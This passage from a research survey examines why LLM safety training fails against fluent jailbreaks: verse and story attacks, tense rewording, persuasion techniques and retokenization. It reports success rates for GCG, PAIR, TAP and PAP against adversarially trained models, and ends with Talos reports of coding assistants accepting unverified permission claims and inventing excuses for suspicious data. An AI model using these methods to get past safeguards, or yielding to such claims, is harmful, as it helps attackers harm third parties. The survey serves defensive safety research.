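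A model that resists attacks written as poems may still fail against other literary forms. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 25 models and Gemini 3 Pro with 40 hand-written stories, each followed by a literary analysis task. The stories succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 62% for the 20 hand-written poems in the earlier study. The three GPT-5 models had given harmful answers to at most 10% of the poems, but every OpenAI model did so for at least 35% of the stories. The requests in the poems and stories were not matched, so part of the difference may come from their subjects.

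It is also unclear which features of the verse make the attack succeed. The converting model was given five of the hand-written poems as style examples, and these combine meter, metaphor and a small story. Bisconti and colleagues did not test these features separately. One clue is that sexual content showed the smallest rise of any category and was also among those where past-tense rewording worked least well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain conspicuous words that trigger a refusal in any tense.

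Some models from 2026 resist at least one kind of fluent attack well. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that persuasive rewordings succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Resistance can therefore vary widely between closely related models. These rates are per attempt, so they can't be compared with the past-tense figures, which allow 20 tries.

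### Other explanations

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. One is mismatched generalization. A model learns from far more varied text in its general training than in its safety training, so it understands many inputs that it never learned to refuse. For example, it may follow a request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. This is nearly the same as Hu and colleagues' claim about coverage error, but it also implies that the gap should widen as models become more capable and understand more kinds of input, unless safety training broadens too.

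The verse study only partly supports that prediction. The largest of the three GPT-5 models was the most vulnerable (6.14%) and the smallest was the least vulnerable (1.47%), perhaps because small models fail to understand the request in a poem. But Claude Opus 4.1 did better than the smaller Sonnet 4.5, and the test with stories showed no substantial effect of model size.

The other reason is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, Wei and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, after which a refusal would read oddly. The attack worked, but it failed when they replaced the phrase with "Hello!". The prompt still contained the unusual instruction, so unfamiliarity alone could not explain the original success.

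Results from OpenAI's o1 models, which reason in writing before they answer, give some support to this explanation. Past-tense requests succeeded in 84% of cases for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, though the answers were often less specific than those of other models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in successful cases the summary of the reasoning often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history. In those cases the model recognized the danger in the new wording but gave something else more weight.

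The two explanations lead to different expectations about persuasion. *Jailbroken* locates the conflict between objectives in the training objective itself, and Wei and colleagues expect that scaling up will not remove it. An undated forum note, *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, separates "cognition attacks," which exploit the circuitry of a particular model, from "generalization attacks," which exploit behavior that training failed to specify. GCG belongs to the first group, and a plea from someone claiming to be under threat belongs to the second. By contrast with *Jailbroken*, the note predicts steady improvement against the second group as the amount of ordinary training data grows. Its division resembles Hu and colleagues' but does not settle every case. The note classifies Base64 as a cognition attack, while Wei and colleagues treat it as their main example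 of poor generalization.

A third explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared models before and after safety training on harmful answers, token by token, and the two versions differed much more at the start than later on. When they forced a Llama 2 7B without safety training to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, when they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models completed it more than half the time.

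This explains why GCG works, since it searches for input that makes the model begin its reply agreeably. Qi and colleagues apply the same explanation to random sampling and to fine-tuning that undoes safety training, but not to rewording. Their finding accounts for what happens after a model has begun to answer, but doesn't explain why changing the tense of a request should make it begin.

One possible remedy is a model that can break off a harmful answer midway. It would need to recognize fewer disguises, because the harmful answer contains much the same material however the request is worded. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a model's activations become easier to detect as a harmful answer goes on, when measured at special marker tokens inserted into the text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training that moves the difference between safe and unsafe models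 away from the first tokens, into a stretch where the model assesses the request before committing to a response. Refusals therefore depend on their opening words because of how developers train models, and developers can change that training.

According to the last explanation, poor generalization is only part of the cause. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 attack methods to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each prompt from 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents language by checking whether both models' activations place the same harmless prompts close together. How strongly a jailbreak worked on the first model and how similar the two models were both predicted whether it would transfer.

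Angell and colleagues then made models more alike on purpose. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and included the first model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model now transferred better to the model it had imitated, although the training data included none of the imitated model's responses to harmful requests. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that developers should add safeguards outside the model. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that, for models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, the original model's activations predicted which jailbreaks would transfer with about 75% accuracy.

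The experiment shows that shared representations help jailbreaks spread between models, but it leaves open whether better coverage would stop them. Two models that group inputs in the same way will also generalize their refusals in the same way from the examples they have seen, so they may have the same gaps. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that some attacks are inherently model-specific. Even GCG suffixes transferred better after the imitation training, so an attack's specificity depends partly on which models are compared.

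How far protection spreads may also depend on how the model represents requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite findings that refusal training in English often carries over to other languages. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but must distinguish past from present. If so, training on an example protects against other requests that the model represents similarly, which may differ from those a human reader would consider similar.

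### An older pattern in image classifiers

A simpler version of this problem appeared in image classifiers before chat models existed. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) and *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found that a classifier trained against one type of perturbation often stayed vulnerable to another. Later work, including *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), trained classifiers on several types together. Training on too narrow a set of changes was enough to cause the earlier failures. Competing objectives and shallow refusals cannot explain them, because an image classifier follows no instructions and writes no replies.

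### What would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations can be true together. Training coverage determines which requests a model has learned to refuse, its representations determine how well those refusals generalize to new wording, and the depth of its refusals determines whether it can still stop once it has started to answer. The sharper disagreement is over whether a model trained with broad coverage would still comply when given a good reason.

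Existing experiments do not answer this, because they mostly test models on the same kind of wording used in training. This was true of the past-tense fine-tuning and of the experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which raising the number of diffusion-written training prompts per harmful behavior from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of diffusion-written attacks from 54% to 22%.

A more decisive experiment would train three copies of one model with equal numbers of refusals. The first copy would see only blunt requests. The second would see many kinds of rewording but no verse. The third would see blunt requests paired with replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, a method Qi and colleagues introduced. All three would then face new harmful requests in verse, half of them with an added reason to comply, along with harmless poems to check for over-refusal. The explanations predict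 different results:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Missing coverage | The copy trained on varied wording resists verse best, with or without the added reason |
| Competing objectives | The copy trained on varied wording resists verse alone, but the added reason overcomes much of its resistance |
| Shallow refusals | The copy trained to refuse midway starts some harmful answers but breaks them off, whatever the wording |
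| Shared representations | Training on varied wording helps only where the model represents the verse much as it represents its training examples |

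## What happens when perturbation-trained models meet fluent attacks

The available tests are simpler than the experiment just described. Researchers attack a perturbation-trained model with both gibberish and fluent requests, then compare it with a model that lacks the training. In these tests, the training helps against fluent attacks, but much less and less reliably than against gibberish. The benefit also depends on the kind of fluent attack. Models trained with CAT usually refuse a harmful request placed unchanged inside a long role-play, but they often comply when the attacker rewrites the request.

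### The same attacks with and without training

*MIXAT* contains the broadest set of such comparisons. Its main tests used 40 HarmBench requests per model. GCG searched for 500 steps on each request, and PAP tried ten persuasion techniques. PAIR ran 20 conversations of up to three rounds. The language model Mixtral rewrote the request, and GPT-4o graded the target's answers to guide the next attempt.

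The table gives attack success rates in percent. The human templates are ones people had circulated online. The last column is the any-attack rate, which also counts plain requests. "Released" models were published by the method's developers, and "retrained" models are new ones made with their code.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | Human templates | PAP | TAP | PAIR | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
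| Zephyr-7B, no added defense | 85 | 90 | 100 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 (released) | 0 | 7.5 | 45 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT (released) | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 70 |
| Llama 3 8B, no added defense | 47.5 | 22.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT (retrained) | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 47.5 | 70 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT (released) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 22.5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
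| Llama 3 8B, LAT (retrained) | 17.5 | 0 | 52.5 | 30 | 20 | 37.5 | 67.5 |

On Llama 3 8B, CAT cut GCG's success rate by 40 percentage points and PAP's by 15. TAP's rate did not change, and PAIR's rose by 2.5 points. On Zephyr, R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but PAP still succeeded for 65% of requests. Some of these defenses give little protection against an attacker who can try every attack. On Llama 3 with CAT, at least one attack worked for 82.5% of requests, compared with 90% without it.

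The released LAT model is the main exception. It stopped GCG and also cut the success rates of TAP from 47.5% to 10%, PAIR from 67.5% to 20%, and PAP from 45% to 22.5%. However, retraining with the public code gave a weaker model, on which PAIR succeeded almost twice as often as on the released one.

LAT was also hard to apply to Zephyr, which had no released LAT version. One retrained variant held PAP, TAP and PAIR to success rates of 30% or less, but its score on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing. The other variant kept almost all of its MMLU score, but TAP and PAIR each succeeded on 85% of requests. LAT can protect against fluent attacks, but the good result comes from a single model.

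Larger models showed the same gap. On Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, CAT cut the success rate of GCG from 70% to 12.5%, but that of PAIR only from 97.5% to 65%. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found no link between size and robustness within families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The frontier models of 2026 had different safety training from all of these models, so the figures may not apply to them. Persuasion rarely worked on Claude Fable 5 in the red-team study mentioned earlier, but a test of a finished model cannot isolate the effect of perturbation training.

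### How far to trust 40 requests

With so few requests, chance alone can move a success rate a long way. A common way to calculate a 95% range for the true rate is the Wilson interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96. PAP succeeded on 12 of 40 requests against Llama 3 with CAT, so p is 0.30 and the range is about 18% to 45%. With 240 requests, the same rate would have a range of about 25% to 36%.

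Comparisons between two models are even less certain. If we treat the two tests as independent samples, the 15-point fall for PAP on Llama 3 could reflect a true change anywhere from a 36-point fall to a 6-point rise, so CAT may not have helped against PAP on that model at all. The 40-point fall for GCG has a range of about 22 to 58 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. Comparing the models request by request would probably narrow these ranges, since both faced the same 40 requests.

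The formula also leaves out variation in the attacks. PAP, TAP and PAIR use a language model that samples text at random, so each run produces different prompts. In three runs against the released CAT model for Zephyr, *MIXAT* found PAIR success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. The table above gives the first run, which is the least favorable to CAT. GCG's success rate varied only between 5% and 7.5%. Results varied most for moderately robust models, and perturbation-trained models are often only moderately robust to fluent attacks.

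A larger test on Zephyr, with 240 requests, gives a better estimate. It left out GCG because that attack would have taken six days of computing per model.

| Attack on Zephyr-7B | No added defense | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| PAP | 76.7% | 38.3% |
| TAP | 87.5% | 38.3% |
| PAIR | 90.4% | 20.8% |

On this model, CAT cut PAIR's success rate by about three quarters and PAP's by half, which is substantial protection and more than the first run suggested. But an attacker who tried these three attacks, AutoDAN and plain requests would still have succeeded on 56.2% of requests.

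Attack success also depends on whether the model's parameters are stored in a compressed 4-bit form, which developers often use to save memory. PAIR succeeded for 55% of requests on a CAT model trained and tested in that form, and for 75% on one trained and tested without compression. GCG's success rate was 12.5% with compression and 25% without it.

### What CAT's developers found

Xhonneux and colleagues designed their experiments to find out whether robustness to shifted embeddings extends to attacks made of real text, and they concluded that it does. The evidence for GCG is strong. Across versions of Gemma, resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to GCG had a correlation of 0.99. The results for PAIR, again on 40 requests, are more mixed:

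| Model | Before training | After CAT | After CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 27.5% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 77.5% | Not reported |
| Zephyr-7B | 87.5% | 10% | Not reported |

The paper labels the trained Zephyr model as CAPO in its results table but describes it as CAT in its text and list of training settings. The 10% figure falls within the spread of the three PAIR runs in *MIXAT*, although it looks far from the 42.5% given there. The two papers nearly agree on Mistral-7B, for which *MIXAT* reports a fall from 95% to 80%.

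The results for Phi-3 Mini are the best evidence that training on shifted embeddings can protect against a fluent attack. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on this model, while CAPO, the variant that compares the model with its original version, reduced it to zero. Zero successes in 40 requests is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. CAPO protected Gemma much less, so the loss function's effect seems to depend on the model.

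Xhonneux and colleagues also studied a mild form of rewording, polite phrasing. While chatting with their models and with R2D2, they noticed that the models refused requests beginning with "Tell me" but answered the same requests beginning with "Could you please". Harmful training requests are mostly commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse a grammatical form. They then built a test set of politely worded harmful requests, on which CAT cut the attack success rate from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr, from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral and from 25% to 10% on Phi-3. The classifier missed several harmful answers, so the true rates are probably higher, but the trained models still did better on polite requests than the informal chats suggested.

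CAT also worked well against prompts that contain many invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 64 such examples in the prompt, CAT cut the attack's success rate to zero, from 85% on Phi-3, 42% on Gemma and 100% on Mistral. In the *MIXAT* tests, an improved version of this attack succeeded for 94% of requests on the ordinary Llama 3 8B and for none on the versions trained with CAT or LAT.

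### Rewriting the request

Readability alone therefore does not determine which attacks succeed. The next table sorts the main attacks by what they do to the harmful request. The CAT columns are averages over the six models retrained with CAT in *MIXAT*: Zephyr, Mistral, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The R2D2 columns come from Mazeika and colleagues, who compared R2D2 with Zephyr on 200 requests. The two studies count successes differently, so each "before" figure is comparable only with the "after" figure beside it.

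| Attack | What happens to the request | CAT: before | CAT: after | R2D2: before | R2D2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Stays intact, with gibberish after it | 68.3% | 15.8% | 90.5% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Stays intact, with a long role-play around it | 60.0% | 1.7% | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| Human templates | Stays intact, with a ready-made role-play around it | 97.1% | 7.5% | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| Zero-shot | A language model words it afresh, without feedback | – | – | 79.3% | 1.6% |
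| PAP | A language model rewrites it to persuade | 65.8% | 35.0% | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| TAP | A language model rewrites it repeatedly | 73.3% | 51.3% | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites it repeatedly | 86.3% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 57.5% |

AutoDAN and the human templates produce readable prompts, yet CAT stopped them at least as well as it stopped GCG. All three attacks leave the original request in the prompt. CAT's training starts from such requests, which seems to help the model detect them among hundreds of words of role-play. Mistral-7B is a partial exception, because human templates still succeeded against it for 32.5% of requests.

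PAP, TAP and PAIR reword the request, and adversarial training reduced their success much less. CAT lowered PAP's success rate on all six models and PAIR's on five. But averaged over the six, it removed about three quarters of GCG's successes, under half of PAP's and only a fifth of PAIR's.

TAP and PAIR learn from the target's answers, but this alone doesn't explain why they still work against R2D2. AutoDAN also tunes its prompts to the target and nearly always failed, while PAP uses no feedback and often succeeded. Feedback still makes some difference. Mazeika and colleagues also tested an attack in which a language model starts from zero-shot prompts and uses the target's reactions to choose examples for writing better ones. R2D2 reduced that attack's success rate only from 77% to 47%.

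The zero-shot result suggests that new wording alone is not enough to get past R2D2 either. R2D2 refused nearly all of these prompts, even though a language model had newly written each one, but it gave harmful answers to 20.7% of the persuasive prompts. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over all attempts for both attacks, so the two results are comparable. Persuasion lowered the success rate on ordinary Zephyr from 83% for plain requests to 31.1%, but raised it on R2D2 from 1% to 20.7%.

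Most likely, R2D2 learned to recognize plainly stated harmful requests, and persuasive rewriting gives those requests a purpose or setting that hides or outweighs what the model recognizes. However, the zero-shot prompts may have stayed closer to the original wording, and the comparison did not control for that.

R2D2 also did poorly on requests that came with background material. In HarmBench's "contextual" requests, the harmful task follows a passage of text and refers to it. With no attack, R2D2 gave harmful answers to 48% of these 100 requests, compared with 1% of the standard ones. Ordinary Zephyr answered similar shares of both (86% and 83%), so the difference came mainly from a weakening of R2D2's protection. Even GCG succeeded more often than it had on standard requests, reaching 21% on contextual ones. The coverage explanation fits this result well, since R2D2 trained on GCG and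 only the kind of request changed.

### Conflicting results for R2D2

*HarmBench* (Mazeika et al.) and *MIXAT* report very different attack success rates against R2D2. *HarmBench* reports higher rates than *MIXAT* for PAIR (57.5% versus 7.5%) and TAP (76.5% versus 15%), but a lower rate for PAP (20.7% versus 65%).

The PAP results probably differ because the two studies counted successes differently. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over five persuasive rewordings of each request. *MIXAT* used ten, and all its rates on 40 requests are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it counted a request as one success if any rewording worked. At 20.7% per rewording, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once for about 90% of requests, which is more than enough to explain the higher figure. The same difference in counting could explain why human templates scored 5.2% in one study and 45% in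 the other.

Neither counting nor the small number of requests can explain the results for PAIR and TAP. Three successes out of 40 suggest a true rate of about 3% to 20%, well below 57.5%. The version of PAIR in *MIXAT* was not simply weaker either, since it succeeded more often than the HarmBench version on ordinary Zephyr (97.5% versus 70%).

The difference in graders is one possible cause. Both teams had Mixtral rewrite the requests for PAIR, but Mazeika and colleagues also used Mixtral in place of closed models inside the attacks, while *MIXAT* used GPT-4o to grade the answers. Changing the grader changes which attempts PAIR improves and which one it submits.

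The input format is another possible factor. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 behaves very differently depending on whether its input has the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. Random variation between runs may also have contributed, as it did for CAT.

Other results suggest the low figures are the misleading ones. Xhonneux and colleagues list PAIR's success against R2D2 as 60% in their results table, though their text gives 40%. *MIXAT* also reports results for prompts written against one model and then used on another. PAIR prompts written against the CAT model succeeded on R2D2 for 20% of requests, and TAP prompts written against ordinary Zephyr succeeded for 25%. Both did better than the attacks aimed at R2D2 itself. An attack normally works best on the model that gives it feedback, so the searches against R2D2 may have gone wrong.

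R2D2 also did badly on a second set of 40 harmful requests, from a collection called XSTest. It refused all of them in their plain form, but PAIR succeeded on 87.5% and TAP on 62.5%. On ordinary Zephyr, the rates were 90% for PAIR and 80% for TAP. Together, the results indicate that R2D2 offers little protection against either attack.

### From one perturbation to another

Protection against one attack doesn't always extend to another, even when both change only the form of a request. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) studies a perturbation that changes how text is split into tokens but not the text itself. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one fixed way, but "window", for example, could also reach the model as "win" and "dow" instead of as one token. The AdvTok attack searches for a split that makes the model answer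 a harmful request. It succeeded for 40% of 200 requests on OLMo-2-7B, an open model.

AdvTok seems to interfere with the model's refusal more than with its understanding of the request. Wolf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations. It recognized every harmful request when the text was tokenized normally, but only 31.7% under AdvTok. A second classifier, which identified the topic of the request, lost no more accuracy under AdvTok than under random tokenizations of the same length.

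To defend the model, Wolf and colleagues trained it to respond to unusual splits of a prompt as it had responded to the normal one. For each prompt, they drew eight random splits and trained on the two that changed the model's behavior most, along with the normal split. Choosing those two is a small version of the worst-case search in adversarial training. The training cut AdvTok's success rate from 40% to about 2%. Training on milder splits left it at 16.5%. The milder splits lengthened prompts by 28% on average, while the original ones more than tripled their length.

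Random character substitutions raised the original model's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5%. The trained models stayed at 1% or below, although their training data contained no altered characters. The harmful requests in the training data were essential, since a model trained only on harmless prompts reached 26.5%.

The results were less consistent for adversarial suffixes, which Wolf and colleagues generated with BEAST, a faster alternative to GCG. Some versions of the training made BEAST more successful on OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 than it had been on the original models. Only one version, which matched the model's activations at the end of the prompt, reduced the success of both AdvTok and BEAST on all three models tested. That version also lowered the two smaller models' accuracy on ordinary benchmarks more than any other version did.

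Another experiment by Wolf and colleagues, on Llama 3.2 3B, is relevant to the coverage explanation. They cut the number of distinct training prompts to a half, a quarter and an eighth, and in some runs made up the difference with extra splits of the remaining prompts. With the training method that compares the model's outputs, every cut made the model easier to attack. The extra splits did not help, and at the lowest numbers of prompts they made the model even easier to attack. More variation in form could not replace variation in content, as Hu and colleagues' argument would predict. But a method that compared activations throughout the reply hardly depended on the number of prompts, so how much variety is needed depends on the training method.

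### Filters and smoothing

Defenses that leave the model unchanged have a similar limit. Pratap and colleagues audited six of them on open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 public jailbreak prompts. Most of these defenses are designed for attacks that contain something odd, fragile or removable. A filter that looks for improbable text flagged none of 3,000 test records. Another method deletes the end of a prompt piece by piece to expose the harmful request, but the attack success rate stayed the same however much it deleted. Random character changes, which are meant to break gibberish suffixes, raised the success rate. A monitor that follows a conversation over several turns raised no alert in 87.9% of successful jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues did not tailor their prompts to any of the defenses, so an attacker who knew which one was in place could probably do better.

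## Persuasion as an attack

A persuasive request gives a model a reason to comply, which may be a claim of official standing, a research citation, an appeal to sympathy or a tight deadline. Such reasons often should affect the answer. A nurse asking about drug doses needs a fuller reply than an anonymous stranger, and a user who points out a mistake should get a correction. A model can learn to ignore gibberish suffixes with little loss of usefulness because they have no honest use, but ignoring reasons would make it worse at ordinary work. It can rarely check whether the reasons it is given are true.

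### Forty techniques

In the founding study, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing and grouped them into 15 strategies. They list some techniques as ethical, such as logical appeal and expert endorsement, and others as unethical, such as threats and false promises. They define each technique and give an example in which someone uses it to urge a smoker to quit.

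Their first experiment compared the techniques on GPT-3.5. They took three harmful requests from each of the 14 categories that OpenAI's usage policies then prohibited. A fine-tuned language model rewrote each request 20 times with each technique, which gave 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests. Logical appeal and authority endorsement worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats worked less well. The attacks succeeded most often on requests about fraud and illegal activity, and less often on those involving hate or violence.

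The most effective technique also depended on the subject. Logical appeal worked well for unlicensed legal advice and less well for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions showed the opposite pattern. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers cannot solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

The success rate of over 92% comes from a second experiment, with 50 requests and five models. Each trial went through the 40 techniques, each in a new conversation, until GPT-4, acting as judge, gave an answer the highest harmfulness score. The attack had up to ten trials per request, or up to 400 prompts. It succeeded for 92% of requests on both Llama 2 7B and GPT-4, and for 94% on GPT-3.5.

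With 400 independent prompts, a success rate of only 0.63% per prompt would reach 92%. A judge that wrongly gave the top score to 0.63% of harmless answers would produce the same result. The first experiment found much higher rates for the better techniques, so persuasion clearly worked on GPT-3.5, but the 92% figure also depends on how many prompts the attacker tried.

Zeng and colleagues compared PAP with other attacks using three trials instead of ten:

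| Attack | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand the arguments better. The evidence for this is thin. After three trials, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed by only one request out of 50, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable. The Claude models resisted all three attacks almost completely. Zeng and colleagues point to Anthropic's use of feedback from an AI model during training as a possible cause but did not test this.

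PAP's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tried five persuasion techniques on three open models, with 50 requests per model. Their language-model judge counted 79 successes out of 150 and their trained classifier counted 10. The language-model judge's count was the highest it gave any of the eight attacks they tested. The two procedures also selected answers differently, so the gap does not come only from disagreement about the same text.

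### Defenses that look for something odd

Zeng and colleagues also tested seven defenses that leave the model unchanged, two of which rewrite the prompt before the model answers. Paraphrasing the prompt cut PAP's success rate on Llama 2 from 92% to 34%, but only to 60% on GPT-4. Splitting the text into different tokens cut the rate to 24% on Llama 2 and 76% on GPT-4.

The other five try to detect harmful prompts, mostly by changing the prompt at random and checking whether the model's response changes. Random insertions did not change the rate on Llama 2 and lowered it only from 92% to 86% on GPT-4, probably because a few typing errors don't alter the argument in a persuasive paragraph.

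Defenses designed for persuasion worked better, including new safety instructions in the system prompt and a step that summarizes the user's prompt. These defenses also helped against other kinds of attack. However, summarizing, like paraphrasing, also alters harmless prompts and can remove details that an honest user needs the model to consider.

### Persuasion on newer models

PAP's success rate varies widely across later models. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), which used PAP as a comparison for another attack, reports rates of 0% on o3-mini, 4% on Qwen3, 18% on GPT-5, 58% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 84% on DeepSeek-R1.

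Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study of Claude models mentioned earlier, used far more requests and a stricter test of success. It sent each model one persuasive version of each of 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if four of five judge models agreed. Franco also tried encodings, ciphers and fixed templates, but only on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, where they succeeded in at most 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts per model. Developers seem to have dealt with those disguises more thoroughly than with persuasion, at least on Opus 4.8.

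Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which can never count as harmful. The next table leaves such replies out.

| Success rate among non-empty replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search (TAP) | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

The three models resist tree search about equally well once they reply, but they differ greatly in their resistance to persuasion. Part of the rise in persuasion's success rate from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may come from better prompts, because Franco used a newer language model to write them for Fable 5.1. Better prompts should also have helped tree search, but its success rate rose much less. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

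These low rates could also be high under the rules of the 2024 study. If every attempt on Fable 5 succeeded independently at the overall rate of 0.42%, which counts empty replies as failures, at least one of 400 attempts would succeed for about 81% of requests. The real figure would probably be lower, since successes tend to cluster on certain requests, but nobody has run that test.

Franco also read some of the answers to persuasive prompts that all five judges had marked as harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then complied. This complicates Qi and colleagues' finding that a Llama 2 model forced to begin with a refusal almost never went on to give a harmful answer.

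### Testing the reason separately from the wording

PAP rewrites the whole request, so a success could come from the new wording or from the added reason. Two experiments led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School came closer to separating these two effects by comparing each persuasive prompt with a control that lacked the persuasive element. They tested seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team.

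In the preliminary study reported in *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Persuasion raised the model's compliance rate from 33.3% to 72.0%.

The larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. There were 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

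The table shows the share of conversations in which the models complied. The 2025 columns cover only the request for an insult.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | 2025: control | 2025: persuasive | 2026: control | 2026: persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A respected expert in place of an unknown person | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | An earlier, easier request that the model has met | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
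| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A claim of greater effort on the model's behalf | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A deadline | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | A claim that many others do the same | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family tie or a shared identity | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

In the 2026 study, persuasion raised compliance in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The effect is therefore not limited to one developer's training. Its average size is less certain. Commitment produced the largest increase, but in the published example the control prompt contains only the question, while in the persuasive version the model has already answered a similar one. The model may be imitating that earlier answer rather than responding to social pressure. Without commitment,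 the average increase falls from 16 points to about 12.

The authority prompts were more closely matched. In the published example, they differ only in whether a stranger or a famous scientist of the past asks the question. A lack of training on unusual wording can't easily explain why two nearly identical prompts produced different results, which favors the view that the reason itself influences the model. However, a scientist who died long ago also makes the scene more obviously fictional, which could have the same effect.

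Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the 16-point increase does not apply to requests that a model refuses every time. They also tested the smaller models in each company's range. The increase was much smaller than in the preliminary study. Reasoning may have contributed to this, since the models' reasoning sometimes identified the flattery, but the models and most of the requests had also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

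### Claims of permission in real attacks

Real attackers may need much less elaborate persuasion. For *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis, security researchers at Cisco's Talos collected prompt logs that AI coding tools had stored and attackers had left exposed. They found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the user wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied. Many users claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, while others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a program in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws.

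In one case, a bulk email operator wanted to write to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had no relationship with the company and that the messages would mislead them. The operator replied that they were former users of the company's website, and the model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection. The names of the data files suggested that the addresses came from elsewhere, but the model invented an explanation for them.

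Another user asked for a tool to flood computers with traffic, supposedly to test the defenses of a home network. The model asked about the targets and then built the tool. It began to object when the conversation showed that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but by then the basic tool worked.

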